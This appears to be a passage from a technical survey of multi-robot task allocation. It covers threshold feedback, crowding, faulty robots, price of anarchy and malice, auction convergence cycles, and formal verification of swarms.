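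Feedback can bring the group to that point. Suppose the threshold is 4, and the need starts at 4, rises by 2 each round, and falls by 1 for each robot at work, though never below zero. The table shows the number of robots at work in each round, assuming the actual response always equals the average.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold, current information | 5.0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
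| Same threshold, information one round old | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Varied thresholds, information one round old | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The group overshoots once or twice and then settles at two robots when its information is current, but it never settles when the information is one round old. Five robots work in the second round because they still see a need of 4, although the first five have already cut it to 1. Later the robots see a need of zero and stay idle while work piles up. Every robot follows its rule, so by the three-step test these swings between crowding and neglect are an emergent failure.

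In the last row, two robots have a threshold of 1 and the other eight a threshold of 9. The two eager robots handle the ordinary need, and the rest seldom join unless it grows. The general reason why this damps the swings is that a small rise in the need brings in

(2/s) × Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

more robots per unit of need. If two robots respond on average, the sum equals 2 − ΣPᵢ², which is largest when all the robots have the same probability. Near the settled need of 2, one more unit of need brings in 1.6 more robots if their thresholds are identical and about 0.7 if they vary as above. With information one round old, small swings grow when this number is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

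Honeybees seem to benefit from the same effect. *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat* points out that temperature changes reach some bees later than others, and that bees probably differ in when they start to respond. Some begin cooling the hive while others are still heating it, which steadies the temperature but wastes energy. Varied thresholds have a drawback for robots too. The two low-threshold robots do most of the work, and if one breaks down, the need must rise from 2 to about 3.5 before the others make up for it.

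Identical robots can instead be slow to leave a task. In *Self-Stabilizing Task Allocation In Spite of Noise* (2018), ants receive only a noisy signal of "lack" or "overload" for each task. An ant takes two readings, and if both show overload, it leaves its task with only a small probability, so the group sheds surplus workers gradually rather than all at once.

### Robots in each other's way

Extra robots can also reduce output by taking up space. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2002) modelled robots that gather small objects. When the robots only had to pick the objects up, larger groups did more work in total, but each robot did less.

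Results were worse when the robots also had to carry the objects home, because they crowded together there. According to a later account of the model, *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, the time to finish the job fell as the group grew and then began to rise. Simulations with one to ten robots and 20 objects agreed well with this. The model estimates the time for a trip home as

16 × (1 + 0.08 × τ × N) seconds

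where N is the number of robots and τ is how long a robot spends avoiding each one it meets. If τ is 3 seconds, a trip takes 35 seconds in a group of five and 54 seconds in a group of ten. If every robot were carrying something, ten robots would deliver only 29% more than five.

In this formula, another robot still adds a little to the group's output as long as τ stays the same. But in the simulations τ grew with the size of the group, because a robot that dodged one teammate often had to dodge again. The trip time then grows with the square of N, and beyond some size each added robot lowers the group's output. The layout also matters. Home was at the edge of the arena in this study, whereas Sugawara and colleagues put it in the centre, where there was less crowding. In their model, doubling the number of robots that worked without communicating halved the time.

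In a simplified simulation of the cloakroom with only five robots, Abeywickrama and colleagues found the robots avoiding each other more often than searching, picking up or dropping off. They warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress.

Robots can also block the work by waiting. Ijspeert and colleagues had teams of two to six real robots pull four sticks out of the ground. Each stick takes two robots, so the first to find one lifts it halfway and waits for help. When there are more robots than sticks, it can wait indefinitely because some robot is always free to help. Teams of two or three eventually stop completely under the same rule, because every robot is holding a stick and none is left to help. These smaller teams do best if a waiting robot lets go after a well-chosen time.

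### A robot that half fails

A broken robot fails the second step of the test, so it counts as an ordinary fault. But it can hold back healthy robots that are following their rules, and the harm depends more on which of its parts still work than on how badly it is broken.

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) studied a swarm that stays together by radio and moves towards a beacon. A robot that loses contact with a neighbour may turn back. They considered how six kinds of fault would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together and surrounding the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot stopped moving while its radio still worked, so it could hold the whole swarm in place. A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because the others drove around it.

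Jammed wheels would cause similar trouble in the room search. If R2 can't move but still sends its heartbeat signal, it keeps its claim on room B, and no robot searches that room.

Winfield and Nembrini put the effect on reliability into a formula:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here p₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and p₆ is the chance that it fails completely. The swarm succeeds if no robot has a motor-only failure and at least one robot still works. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, reliability is 90% for one robot, 99.6% for three, 99.0% for ten and 90% again for a hundred. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking the best size of three or four robots literally. The formula assumes that one robot with failed motors always anchors the swarm and ruins the mission, but in some of their simulations the swarm pulled free.

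In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested ten small robots that use infrared light to stay together. They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get away from them, running each case ten times.

| | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| No slowdown (for comparison) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
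| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 seconds, in the 6 runs that succeeded |

In the other four runs with two half-failed robots, the swarm never reached the beacon. The half-failed robots kept flashing their infrared signals, and healthy robots stayed near them.

More robots do not solve this problem. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that its escape time grows in proportion to its size, at 87.9 seconds per robot. From the trials, they assume that the swarm can escape if at least 90% of its robots work. The chance that at least k of N robots still work after time t is

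Σ C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N, with r = e^(−t/M)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and M is the average time before a robot fails. Bjerknes and Winfield use eight hours for M, from a two-year study of 13 robots. Setting t to the escape time gives:

| Robots | Escape time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Average failures in that time | Reliability |
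|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 4.6 | 51% |

Failures during an escape grow roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to escape. The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size, which limits how large a reliable swarm can be. More reliable robots raise that limit. If a robot runs for an average of 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 is 90% reliable.

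The 90% rule comes from trials with ten robots and may not hold for forty. The calculation is also specific to work that robots must do together. When each robot can finish a task alone, as in the search for rooms, a stuck robot fails to finish its own task and may get in the way, but it doesn't hold the others in place.

Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that swarms need something like an immune response, in which healthy robots detect failed ones and limit their influence. They cite a method by Christensen and colleagues in which robots flash in unison, as some fireflies do, and working robots find the failed ones and physically remove them. A partially failed robot is harder to detect because it may still send the right signals. Millard (2016) developed a way for robots to detect faults in each other using internal models of how a robot should behave. For instance, if R2 has claimed room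 B, it should be driving there, unless rubble is blocking its way.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with potential faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this approach did at least as well as reacting to faults after they occurred. It suits gradual wear better than sudden damage, which happens without warning.

### How an attacker can use these effects

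With a small change, an attacker can turn each of these effects into a large loss. The experiments above had no attackers, so the following cases are inferences from their results and the models.

In the threshold example, an attacker can make a steady group swing between five robots and none by delaying every report by one round, without altering any of them. A false signal can also draw robots away from other work. If the need is 2 and an attacker makes it look like 4, perhaps by placing a heater near a temperature sensor, the average number of identical robots that respond rises from two to five. With the varied thresholds, it rises only to 3.2.

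The stick-pulling team has a sharper threshold. Six robots that wait indefinitely can keep working with four sticks, but if an attacker plants three more, the sticks outnumber the robots and the work eventually stops. A time limit on waiting keeps the work from stopping completely, though the team still loses time.

An attacker with access to one of Bjerknes and Winfield's robots would do more damage by disabling its motors than by destroying it. A dead robot delayed the swarm by 59 seconds, while one with only its motors disabled delayed it by 551 seconds.

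### The price of anarchy

Robots can also settle on a poor allocation because none of them can improve it alone. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The price of anarchy compares the worst such equilibrium with the best possible outcome:

price of anarchy = total at the worst equilibrium / best possible total

A designer can try to improve this ratio by choosing what each agent values. One common choice is the agent's marginal contribution, which is how much the team's total would fall without it. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 each maximize this amount and can see where the others are going. If two robots search the same room, only the higher score counts toward the total.

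In one equilibrium, R1 goes to C, R2 to A and R3 to B, for a total of 2 + 8 + 5 = 15. R1 adds 2 points in C. It would also add 2 in A, raising that room's score from 8 to 10, but only 1 in B. R2 and R3 would both add less by moving. The other equilibria have totals of 18, 20 and 23, so the price of anarchy is 15/23, or about 65%.

Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, note that many game-theoretic designs guarantee at least half the best possible total. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, examined how this guarantee depends on which agents can see each other's choices when tasks count once however many agents do them. With any gap in communication, no design can guarantee more than half. Designs based on marginal contributions still guarantee half if at least one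 agent in every pair can see the other's choice, so one-way links can be enough.

The guarantee holds only when each task can be done by one robot alone. Suppose lifting a door is worth 100 points and takes two robots, and two robots are each busy with a separate job worth 1 point. Neither gains by going to the door alone, so both can stay where they are, for a total of 2 points instead of 100. The ratio of the best possible total to theirs grows without limit as the door's value rises. *Distributed Planning for Serving Cooperative Tasks with Time Windows* (2021) likewise found no general limit on the loss when tasks need several robots.

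Where robots can work alone, bad equilibria are often easy to leave. In the equilibrium worth 15, R1 loses nothing by moving to A. R2 then adds nothing in A and moves to C, which raises the total to 18. If R2 now moves to B by chance, it gives up 1 point. R3 then adds nothing in B and moves to C, which raises the total to 23. Seaton and Brown found in general that worst cases of this kind are fragile. *ABRA* (2026) uses the same idea in a two-agent algorithm that adds noise to the agents' choices so that they can escape poor equilibria.

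### The price of malice

In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) studied selfish groups that include members who want to cause harm. They defined the price of malice as the loss in such a group divided by the loss in a group whose members are all selfish. They counted only the selfish members' losses, because an attacker could otherwise raise the total just by hurting itself.

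In one example, each computer in a grid decides whether to install antivirus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected neighbours, costing each victim L. Protection works like a shared task because a computer surrounded by protected neighbours can leave the job to them. Attackers say they are protected when they aren't.

If 100 computers are arranged in ten columns of ten, with every second column protected and a loss of L = 10 from each infection, an unprotected computer has a 10% chance of infection, because the virus can reach it only by starting in its column. Its expected loss is therefore 1, the same as the cost of protection, so protecting it would bring no gain. Protection costs 50 in total for the 50 protected computers, and the other 50 have a combined expected loss of 50, for a total of 100.

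If one computer in a protected column falsely claims to be protected, the virus can pass through it, which joins two unprotected columns into a group of 21 computers. The 20 honest computers in that group expect to lose 20 × 10 × 21/100 = 42. The other three unprotected columns still lose 30, and protecting the remaining 49 computers adds 49, for a total of 121. The price of malice for this arrangement is therefore about 1.2. With three liars in neighbouring protected columns it is about 2.3, because each one enlarges the vulnerable group.

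These figures assume that the honest computers act as if there are no liars. If they instead account for the number of liars and plan for the worst case, more of them may install protection, and the total cost can be lower than it would be with no liars. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the "fear factor".

A group can have a low price of anarchy and a high price of malice, or the reverse. The payments that curb selfishness don't deter saboteurs, so Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that often the only solution is to keep attackers out, or at least keep their number small.

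## Proving that an allocation protocol settles

Robots in a poor equilibrium have stopped negotiating, but an auction can also go on forever, with the robots repeatedly claiming and dropping the same rooms. A designer can look for this fault before building anything, because it depends only on the message rules, which set when an agent bids, what it sends, and how it updates its records. The robots' physical behaviour doesn't affect it, so a proof that every list will name R2 as the owner of room B still holds if R2's wheels are jammed.

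### Searching for a run that never settles

*An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* examines the family of auctions that includes CBAA and CBBA. Mirzaei and Esposito wrote the auction rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their agents are computers bidding to host parts of a virtual network, but the results don't depend on what the agents are bidding for.

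A state of the model contains everything that can affect the auction: each agent's bundle, its lists of bids, winners and time stamps, and the messages still waiting to be processed. Each message carries the sender's three lists. At each step, one agent processes one message and updates its own lists. Messages may arrive out of order.

Proving that the protocol settles means checking that all agents eventually hold the same winners and winning bids. This property is weaker than viability, because the agents' lists also match if they all show room B without a winner.

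Model checking tests such a property by searching all the states of a model. With Alloy, the designer sets a scope, which limits the number of agents, items and states. Alloy combines the rules with the negation of the property in one logical formula, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that follows every rule and still violates the property. If it finds none, the property holds for every run within the scope.

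### Two agents that never agree

The search found a failure with only two agents. Agent 1 bids 10 on task A and then 30 on task C. Agent 2 bids 10 on C and then 20 on A. When they exchange bids, agent 1 loses A and so must also release C, which it added later. Agent 2 loses C and must release A. Both bundles are now empty, and the agents place the same bids again.

Each agent lost its first task to a bid that its rival then had to withdraw. This can happen because the scores break the condition of diminishing marginal gain. An agent adds its best task first, so C alone was worth at most 10 to agent 1, but it was worth 30 with A in the bundle. When Mirzaei and Esposito gave both agents scores that fell from 20 to 10, each kept its first task and the agents agreed in the next round.

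Only one of the main combinations of rules tested failed. It combined scores that can rise as the bundle grows with the rule that an agent releases every task that follows a lost one in its bundle. Dropping the release rule would end the cycle, but the recorded scores would be too high. Agent 1 would keep C for 30 and agent 2 would keep A for 20, for a recorded total of 50, although C and A are worth at most 10 each without the tasks the agents lost.

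Johnson, Choi and colleagues, in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*, describe the same two-agent cycle and show that ordinary fuel costs can cause it. Suppose rooms A and B are one minute apart. R1 is five minutes from A and six from B, and R2, at the other end of the corridor, is five minutes from B and six from A. Each room is worth 12 points minus the extra minutes of driving it adds. Under CBBA's rules, the bids go as follows:

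| Round | R1's bids | R2's bids | Result of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 7, then B 11 | B 7, then A 11 | Each loses its first room and releases the other |
| 2 | B 6, then A 12 | A 6, then B 12 | Each loses its first room and releases the other |
| 3 | A 7 | B 7 | R1 holds A and R2 holds B |
| 4 | A 7, then B 11 | B 7, then A 11 | The same as in round 1 |

In round 2, R1 can't beat the recorded bid of 11 for A at first, so it bids on B. Room A is on the way to B and adds no driving, so R1 can now bid 12 for A. In round 3 the robots agree, but then each notices that the other's room is only a minute from its own and has a recorded bid of just 7.

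The robots' lists match at the end of round 3. The property, in the simplified form that Mirzaei and Esposito print, requires only that the lists match at some point in the run, so a run that includes round 3 would satisfy it even though the agreement lasts only one round. A designer who wants a stable allocation has to specify that the agreement lasts.

Because the rules are deterministic, robots that leave a state and later return to it will repeat the same cycle and never settle. A long simulation can't prove this by its length alone. Lott and Honary stopped their static trials after 500 rounds, and a team that had not settled by then could have been in a cycle or just slow.

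### Repairs and what they cost

Choi and colleagues stated the simplest repair as a lemma: never let an agent's score for a task rise above its previous value. In symbols,

c̄ᵢⱼ(t) = min( cᵢⱼ(t), c̄ᵢⱼ(t − 1) )

where cᵢⱼ(t) is the score agent i calculates for task j in round t, and c̄ᵢⱼ(t) is the one it uses. In the corridor, R1's score for B is 6 before it commits to A, so it can never bid more than 6 for B. R1 keeps A, R2 keeps B, and the auction ends with 14 points. One robot searching both rooms would have scored 7 + 11 = 18.

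The repair can do far more harm than that. Johnson and colleagues consider two agents for whom the second task is worth nothing without the first. After the first clash, both agents' scores for both tasks have fallen to zero and can't rise again, so the auction settles with neither task done.

Their own repair, called bid warping, separates the score an agent uses to choose its tasks from the bid it announces. The agent ranks tasks by their true scores, but never announces a bid higher than one already in its bundle:

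announced bid = min( true score, lowest bid already in the bundle )

In the corridor, R1 still values B at 11 after A, but it announces only 7. R2 likewise announces 7 for each room. R1 wins both ties because it is the lower-numbered robot, and R2 can't outbid it afterwards. The robots settle on the allocation worth 18.

The proof relies on agents seeing each other's bids but not each other's scores. The bids in a warped bundle never rise, and for any such bundle, some score function with diminishing gains would have produced the same bids. The auction therefore proceeds as if the agents were using that function, and CBBA's convergence theorem applies. CBBA's guarantee of at least half the best total score also holds, but only for scores computed with that function, so it may mean little for the true scores.

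In simulations with six agents and up to 50 tasks, bid warping did about as well as a central greedy planner. It clearly beat ordinary CBBA run with a substitute score that measured every distance from the agent's starting point.

Bid warping requires an agent to calculate the same score whenever it has the same bundle, so an agent that estimates travel times by random sampling must reuse its samples. Johnson, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, note that these estimates can break the diminishing-gains condition by chance even when the true averages satisfy it. Learned scores carry a similar risk. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) uses a neural network to approximate scores that provably have diminishing gains. The network's errors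 can break the condition, so the agents also cap their bids.

Agents could instead try to detect a cycle and break out of it. Johnson and colleagues advise against this because a cycle can involve any number of agents and tasks, and a team that escapes one may fall into another.

### An agent that keeps bidding

To model a faulty or hostile agent, Mirzaei and Esposito deleted the rule that an agent may not bid again on an item it has lost. As they expected, the search then found runs in which the agents never agreed. The highest bid for each item normally has to cross the network only once, but an agent that keeps sending new bids can restart that process with each one.

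The paper suggests signed messages and bid histories as a remedy but does not model them, and it leaves detection as an open problem. The check therefore shows that the attack works but not that the remedy would stop it.

Repeated bidding is harmless in some other auctions. In *Decentralized Combinatorial Auctions for Multi-Unit Resource Allocation*, Yen and Sun (2018) let bidders revise their bids whenever a competitor does, because otherwise everyone might wait to see the others' bids and the auction would never start. Each bidder wants one fixed combination of resources and compares its bid only with those of bidders who want some of the same items. Yen and Sun argue mathematically that the auction still settles, and in their simulations it chose the same winners as a central auctioneer. Their analysis assumes that bidders revise their bids in their own interest, so it doesn't cover a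 saboteur who wants to keep the auction going.

### Newer checks of distributed teams

Recent machine-checked work covers many parts of the problem, though not CBBA with all its message rules. One of the closest examples is Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, a system in which language-model agents form a team for each task without a central registry. If a member crashes, the team passes its work to a spare agent with the same capability or searches for a replacement. Laws and Nita-Rotaru described these rules in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system may change from step to step, and used its model checker, TLC, to verify three properties:

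- Every completed task had agents assigned for all the capabilities it required.
- No agent believes it belongs to a team that it was not assigned to.
- Every task eventually either completes or fails.

The first two are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and the third is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. Settling is also a liveness property, because an auction can run forever without any single step being wrong.

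Liveness results usually depend on a fairness assumption, for example that an agent with a message waiting will eventually process it. Laws and Nita-Rotaru make the standard fairness assumptions, which a jammer can violate by blocking a link indefinitely. Their result then no longer applies. Their liveness property is also weak, since a team that reports every task as failed would satisfy it.

The model lets the system choose any suitable agent, whereas the real system would choose the least busy one. The safety results therefore hold under any rule for choosing among suitable agents, but they don't show that the choice is good. The published account doesn't give the number of agents in the model.

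*TraceFix* (2026) uses counterexamples from the same model checker to repair coordination protocols for agents. Across 48 tasks, most protocols that used only locks, which let one agent at a time use a resource, needed no repairs. Most repairs were to protocols with many message channels or shared counters. An auction also depends on messages, which is some reason to check its rules before trusting them.

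Machine-checked proofs aren't limited to a fixed team size. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) collects protocols to prove this way, including Byzantine consensus, reliable broadcast, and ways for a group of computers to detect that all of them have finished. An auction could use such protocols as components, but the properties to prove are mainly safety properties, so proving them wouldn't show whether the robots would ever stop bidding.

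### Proofs about auctions and single allocations

Most machine-checked proofs of auctions assume that the bids have already reached one place. *Double Auctions* (2024) verifies methods for matching buyers with sellers, using about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of code, and the proof software generates working programs from that code. *EconCSLib* (2026) used AI to help translate a well-known 2002 paper on combinatorial auctions into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The translation covers the paper's auction theorems but only partly covers its results on how hard the best allocation is to compute. Proofs like these can show that an auction chooses the right winners from a list of bids, but not that R1 and R3 will ever have the same list.

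Another approach is to guarantee each allocation instead of the procedure that produces it. In *SMT-Based Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Tuck, Chen and colleagues (2024) express a delivery problem as logical and arithmetic constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. They proved that any plan the solver returns meets every deadline and capacity limit, and that the solver finds a plan whenever one exists. An auction has no such guarantee, so if CBBA leaves a room unassigned, another allocation might still have covered it.

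The guarantee takes computing time. With an hour for each problem, the best solver finished 184 of 200 test problems with 10 to 30 tasks and up to 20 robots that could each carry three items. In a larger test, where 200 tasks arrived one after another for 20 robots, one solver took about 260 seconds in total on average. The guarantee also depends on the map, since the method uses fixed travel times and leaves collision avoidance to other software. The method needs one computer with all the information.

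### What a small check can miss

Mirzaei and Esposito's search covered only very small teams. With three agents and two items, their first model produced about 259,000 logical clauses, and checking for agreement took about a day on a low-powered 2014 computer. They then simplified how the model represented relations between objects and replaced Alloy's built-in integers with values that the program could only compare. This reduced the model to about 190,000 clauses and the running time to less than two hours.

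Faster computers are of limited help because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of agents and tasks. With three agents and two tasks, each agent's list names one of the three agents, or nobody, as the winner of each task, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of lists. Four agents and three tasks give 5¹², or about 244 million, and ten agents and ten tasks give about 10¹⁰⁴. These figures leave out the bids, the time stamps and the messages in transit.

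An exhaustive search also needs a finite number of states, but bids can take any value. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) notes that model checkers for auctions therefore group bids into classes, such as "higher than someone's valuation". The search can then miss a fault that depends on the exact size of a bid.

Even in a tiny model, a counterexample proves that the rules can fail. The two agents that never agree would still never agree if there were more robots elsewhere in the building. But finding no counterexample proves only that no failure exists within the scope. A model with two agents has no relays, so it can't show what happens when R3 hears about R1's bid only through R2. A model with three agents includes that case but not a cycle that needs four. Since cycles can involve any number of agents, a designer can't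 rule them all out by enlarging the scope one agent at a time.

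## Predicting and proving the behaviour of a whole swarm

Checking one robot's program can show that the robot avoids walls and returns to base before its battery runs out. To check a swarm-level property, the designer has to consider all the robots together, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If each robot can be in five states, such as searching, grabbing, depositing, driving home and resting, a swarm of 20 has

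5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

joint states, and each extra robot multiplies that number by five.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

When all the robots run the same program, the designer can record only how many are in each state. This is called a counting abstraction. With N robots and k states, the number of possible counts is

C(N + k − 1, k − 1)

which comes to 10,626 for 20 robots and five states. A swarm of 500 robots has about 2.7 billion. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, report that PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, can handle as many as 10 billion states.

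The counts leave out which robot is in which state. In the running example, three robots can be spread over three rooms in 27 ways, but these produce only ten different counts. All six allocations with one robot in each room have the same count. A model based on counts can therefore show that the team searches every room, but it can't distinguish the allocation worth 23 from the ones worth 13.

The counts also leave out where the robots are and which of them can communicate. "One robot has failed" could mean that R1 has failed, which leaves R2 and R3 in contact, or that R2 has failed, which cuts R1 off from R3. The designer can include positions in each robot's state, but on a 5-by-5 grid with five states per square, each robot then has 125 states, and 20 robots have about 1.5 × 10²⁴ possible combinations of counts.

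### Probabilities for a foraging swarm

Konur, Dixon and Fisher used counts to study robots that search for food and bring it back to a nest. They started with a diagram of one robot's five states, which gave a probability or a time limit for each change of state. They then gave each state a counter for the number of robots in it and wrote equations that update the counters at every step. PRISM can simulate a single run of this model or search all its runs for a violation of a stated property.

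Each food item added 250 units to the swarm's energy, while a robot used 50 units per step when searching or grabbing and 2 when resting. In runs with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy if the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy if it was below.

To go beyond single runs, Konur and colleagues used PRISM to analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots, varying the probability of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The probability that the swarm's energy stayed at or above its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds was 0.59. In a second model, where food became steadily scarcer, they confirmed with PRISM that the energy never fell below 95% of its starting level during the 10,000-second run.

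The 0.59 seems to be the share of settings under which a swarm keeps its energy up, not the chance that a particular swarm will do so. The equations move average numbers of robots between states and round them to whole numbers, so a swarm with given settings always behaves the same way.

Averaging keeps the model small. Each state has a time limit of 50 seconds, and a model that tracked how many robots had spent how many seconds in each state would have about 8 × 10²⁹ possible combinations of counts for 20 robots. But averaging can give wrong predictions, especially for small teams. If three robots each have a 10% chance of finding food in a given step, the average number that succeed is 0.3, which rounds to zero. The model would then predict that no robot finds food, although at least one would succeed in 27% of steps.

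The model also leaves out collisions and crowding, so it probably overestimates how well large swarms perform. Abeywickrama and colleagues later included this effect in their cloakroom model, which has separate states for robots that are avoiding each other and is based partly on a follow-up article, *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012).

### Proofs for every swarm size

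A result for 100 to 500 robots doesn't cover a swarm of 501. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every number of robots at once. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, start from a template for the robots, a template for their environment, and a property. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Model in full only as many robots as the property mentions, often just one. For all the others, record only which states contain at least one robot.
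2. Check the property on this reduced model. If it holds there, it holds for every swarm size.
3. If it fails, look for a cutoff, which is a swarm size whose answer also applies to every larger swarm.
4. If there is a cutoff, check each size up to it.

Step 2 works because the reduced model includes everything a real swarm could do. When a robot stops searching, for example, the model includes both the case where others are still searching and the case where none are. The model also includes runs that no real swarm could produce, such as one where robots keep leaving a state forever and it never empties, so a failure in step 2 may be a false alarm.

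Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the method on the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot counts the neighbours in range and is "connected" if there are enough of them. A robot that loses its connection turns around. When it is connected again, it turns 90 degrees left or right at random and drives on. They checked whether every robot knows that it will always regain a lost connection.

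The robots moved on a 5-by-5 grid whose opposite edges join. The property held for two robots but failed for one and for three. In the failing run with three robots, two set off east and one west. The one heading west turned around and then followed the other two forever without catching up.

The cutoff turned out to be three, so the property fails for every swarm of three or more robots, and adding robots does not make the swarm hold together. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking the three-robot swarm took 15 seconds. Checking sizes one by one could not have proved the failure for every size. The model with five robots had 2.8 × 10³⁴ states, and the check of seven robots timed out.

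The proof shows that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. If ten robots each choose one of four directions at random, the chance that nine go one way and the tenth goes the opposite way is about 1 in 26,000. For security, the possibility matters more than the odds, because an attacker who can influence the robots' first moves could produce this pattern every time.

On a fixed grid, "every swarm size" also includes odd cases, such as a thousand robots on 25 squares. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, let the size of the arena vary instead. They proved that no program can decide in every case whether such robots are safe if each moves at its own pace, but that a program can if they all move in step.

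Some swarms have no cutoff, so the search for one may never end. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) already describes this limit.

### Which allocators fit these methods

The robot template needs a fixed, finite set of states, so it suits some ways of dividing work better than others. A robot that follows response thresholds is either idle or working on a task, and it reacts to a need that all the robots can sense. If the designer divides that need into a few levels, the template stays the same however many robots join.

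CBBA is hard to model for a swarm of arbitrary size because each robot records the winner of every task, so the number of possible records grows with the team. The Alloy search of small auctions avoided this problem by fixing the number of agents.

Protocols in which robots settle on one of a few shared options fall between these two. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio built a finite model that covers such protocols for any number of robots. The model could show whether a swarm agrees that room A needs searching, but not which robot goes there, because the method leaves out the robots' identities.

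### Swarms with faulty members

A proof about healthy robots doesn't show how many faulty ones a swarm can tolerate. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio added a second template for faulty robots. The designer chooses from a list of faults, such as a variable sticking at its current value, flipping, or drifting up or down. In the model, a faulty robot can show any of the chosen faults at any step, and the proportion of faulty robots is fixed.

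The faults chosen for the alpha algorithm made a robot keep or adopt the wrong direction, miscount its neighbours, or stay in the wrong mode of movement. The healthy robots kept regaining their connections when one robot in four was faulty, but when one in three was, the swarm could split and never regroup.

The tolerance result is consistent with the earlier proof that the algorithm fails even without faults, because the 2017 study assumes that the robots start connected and that, between them, they head in all four directions. This rules out the run where one robot goes west and all the others go east. If 12 robots chose their directions at random, they would miss at least one direction about 13% of the time, and the tolerance result does not apply to those cases.

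Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), used a program to calculate the smallest share of faulty robots that makes a property of the swarm fail. They also studied robots that push an object together, each following the average of the directions it receives from its neighbours. In this case, a faulty robot moved the wrong way.

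| | Cutoff | Smallest share found to break the property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 2 robots | 50% | 16 seconds |
| Alpha algorithm, direction faults only | 4 robots | 33% | 986 seconds |

The property can fail at these percentages, and the theorem guarantees it only below each percentage minus 1/d, where d is a number the user chooses. Kouvaros and colleagues set d equal to the cutoff. For the alpha algorithm, the guaranteed tolerance is anything below 33% − 25%, or about 8%. For pushing an object, the limit is 50% − 50%, so the theorem guarantees no tolerance. Setting d to 20 would narrow the margin to five percentage points, but the program would have to check swarms of up to 20 robots, and four robots already took over 16 minutes.

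The earlier study proves that the alpha algorithm tolerates one faulty robot in four under the study's starting conditions. Its conclusion that the swarm tolerates any share of faulty robots below a third goes slightly beyond its checks, which covered a quarter and a third but nothing in between.

### Adding continuous motion

In all these models, robots move in steps, from one square or state to the next. Real robots move continuously, and a model with coarse steps may miss failures that depend on exact timing, such as two robots entering the cloakroom's buffer zone at once.

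Hybrid models combine a program's discrete decisions with equations for motion or time. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) applies one to robots that come to flash in unison. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the robot flashes and resets its clock, and every other robot multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor, such as 1.3. If this brings a robot's clock to 1 or more, that robot also flashes and resets its clock.

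Suppose two clocks start at 0 and 0.8:

| | First robot's clock | Second robot's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second robot flashes | 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 | 0 |
| First robot flashes | 0 | 0.74 × 1.3 = 0.96 |
| Second robot flashes | 0.04 × 1.3 = 0.05 | 0 |
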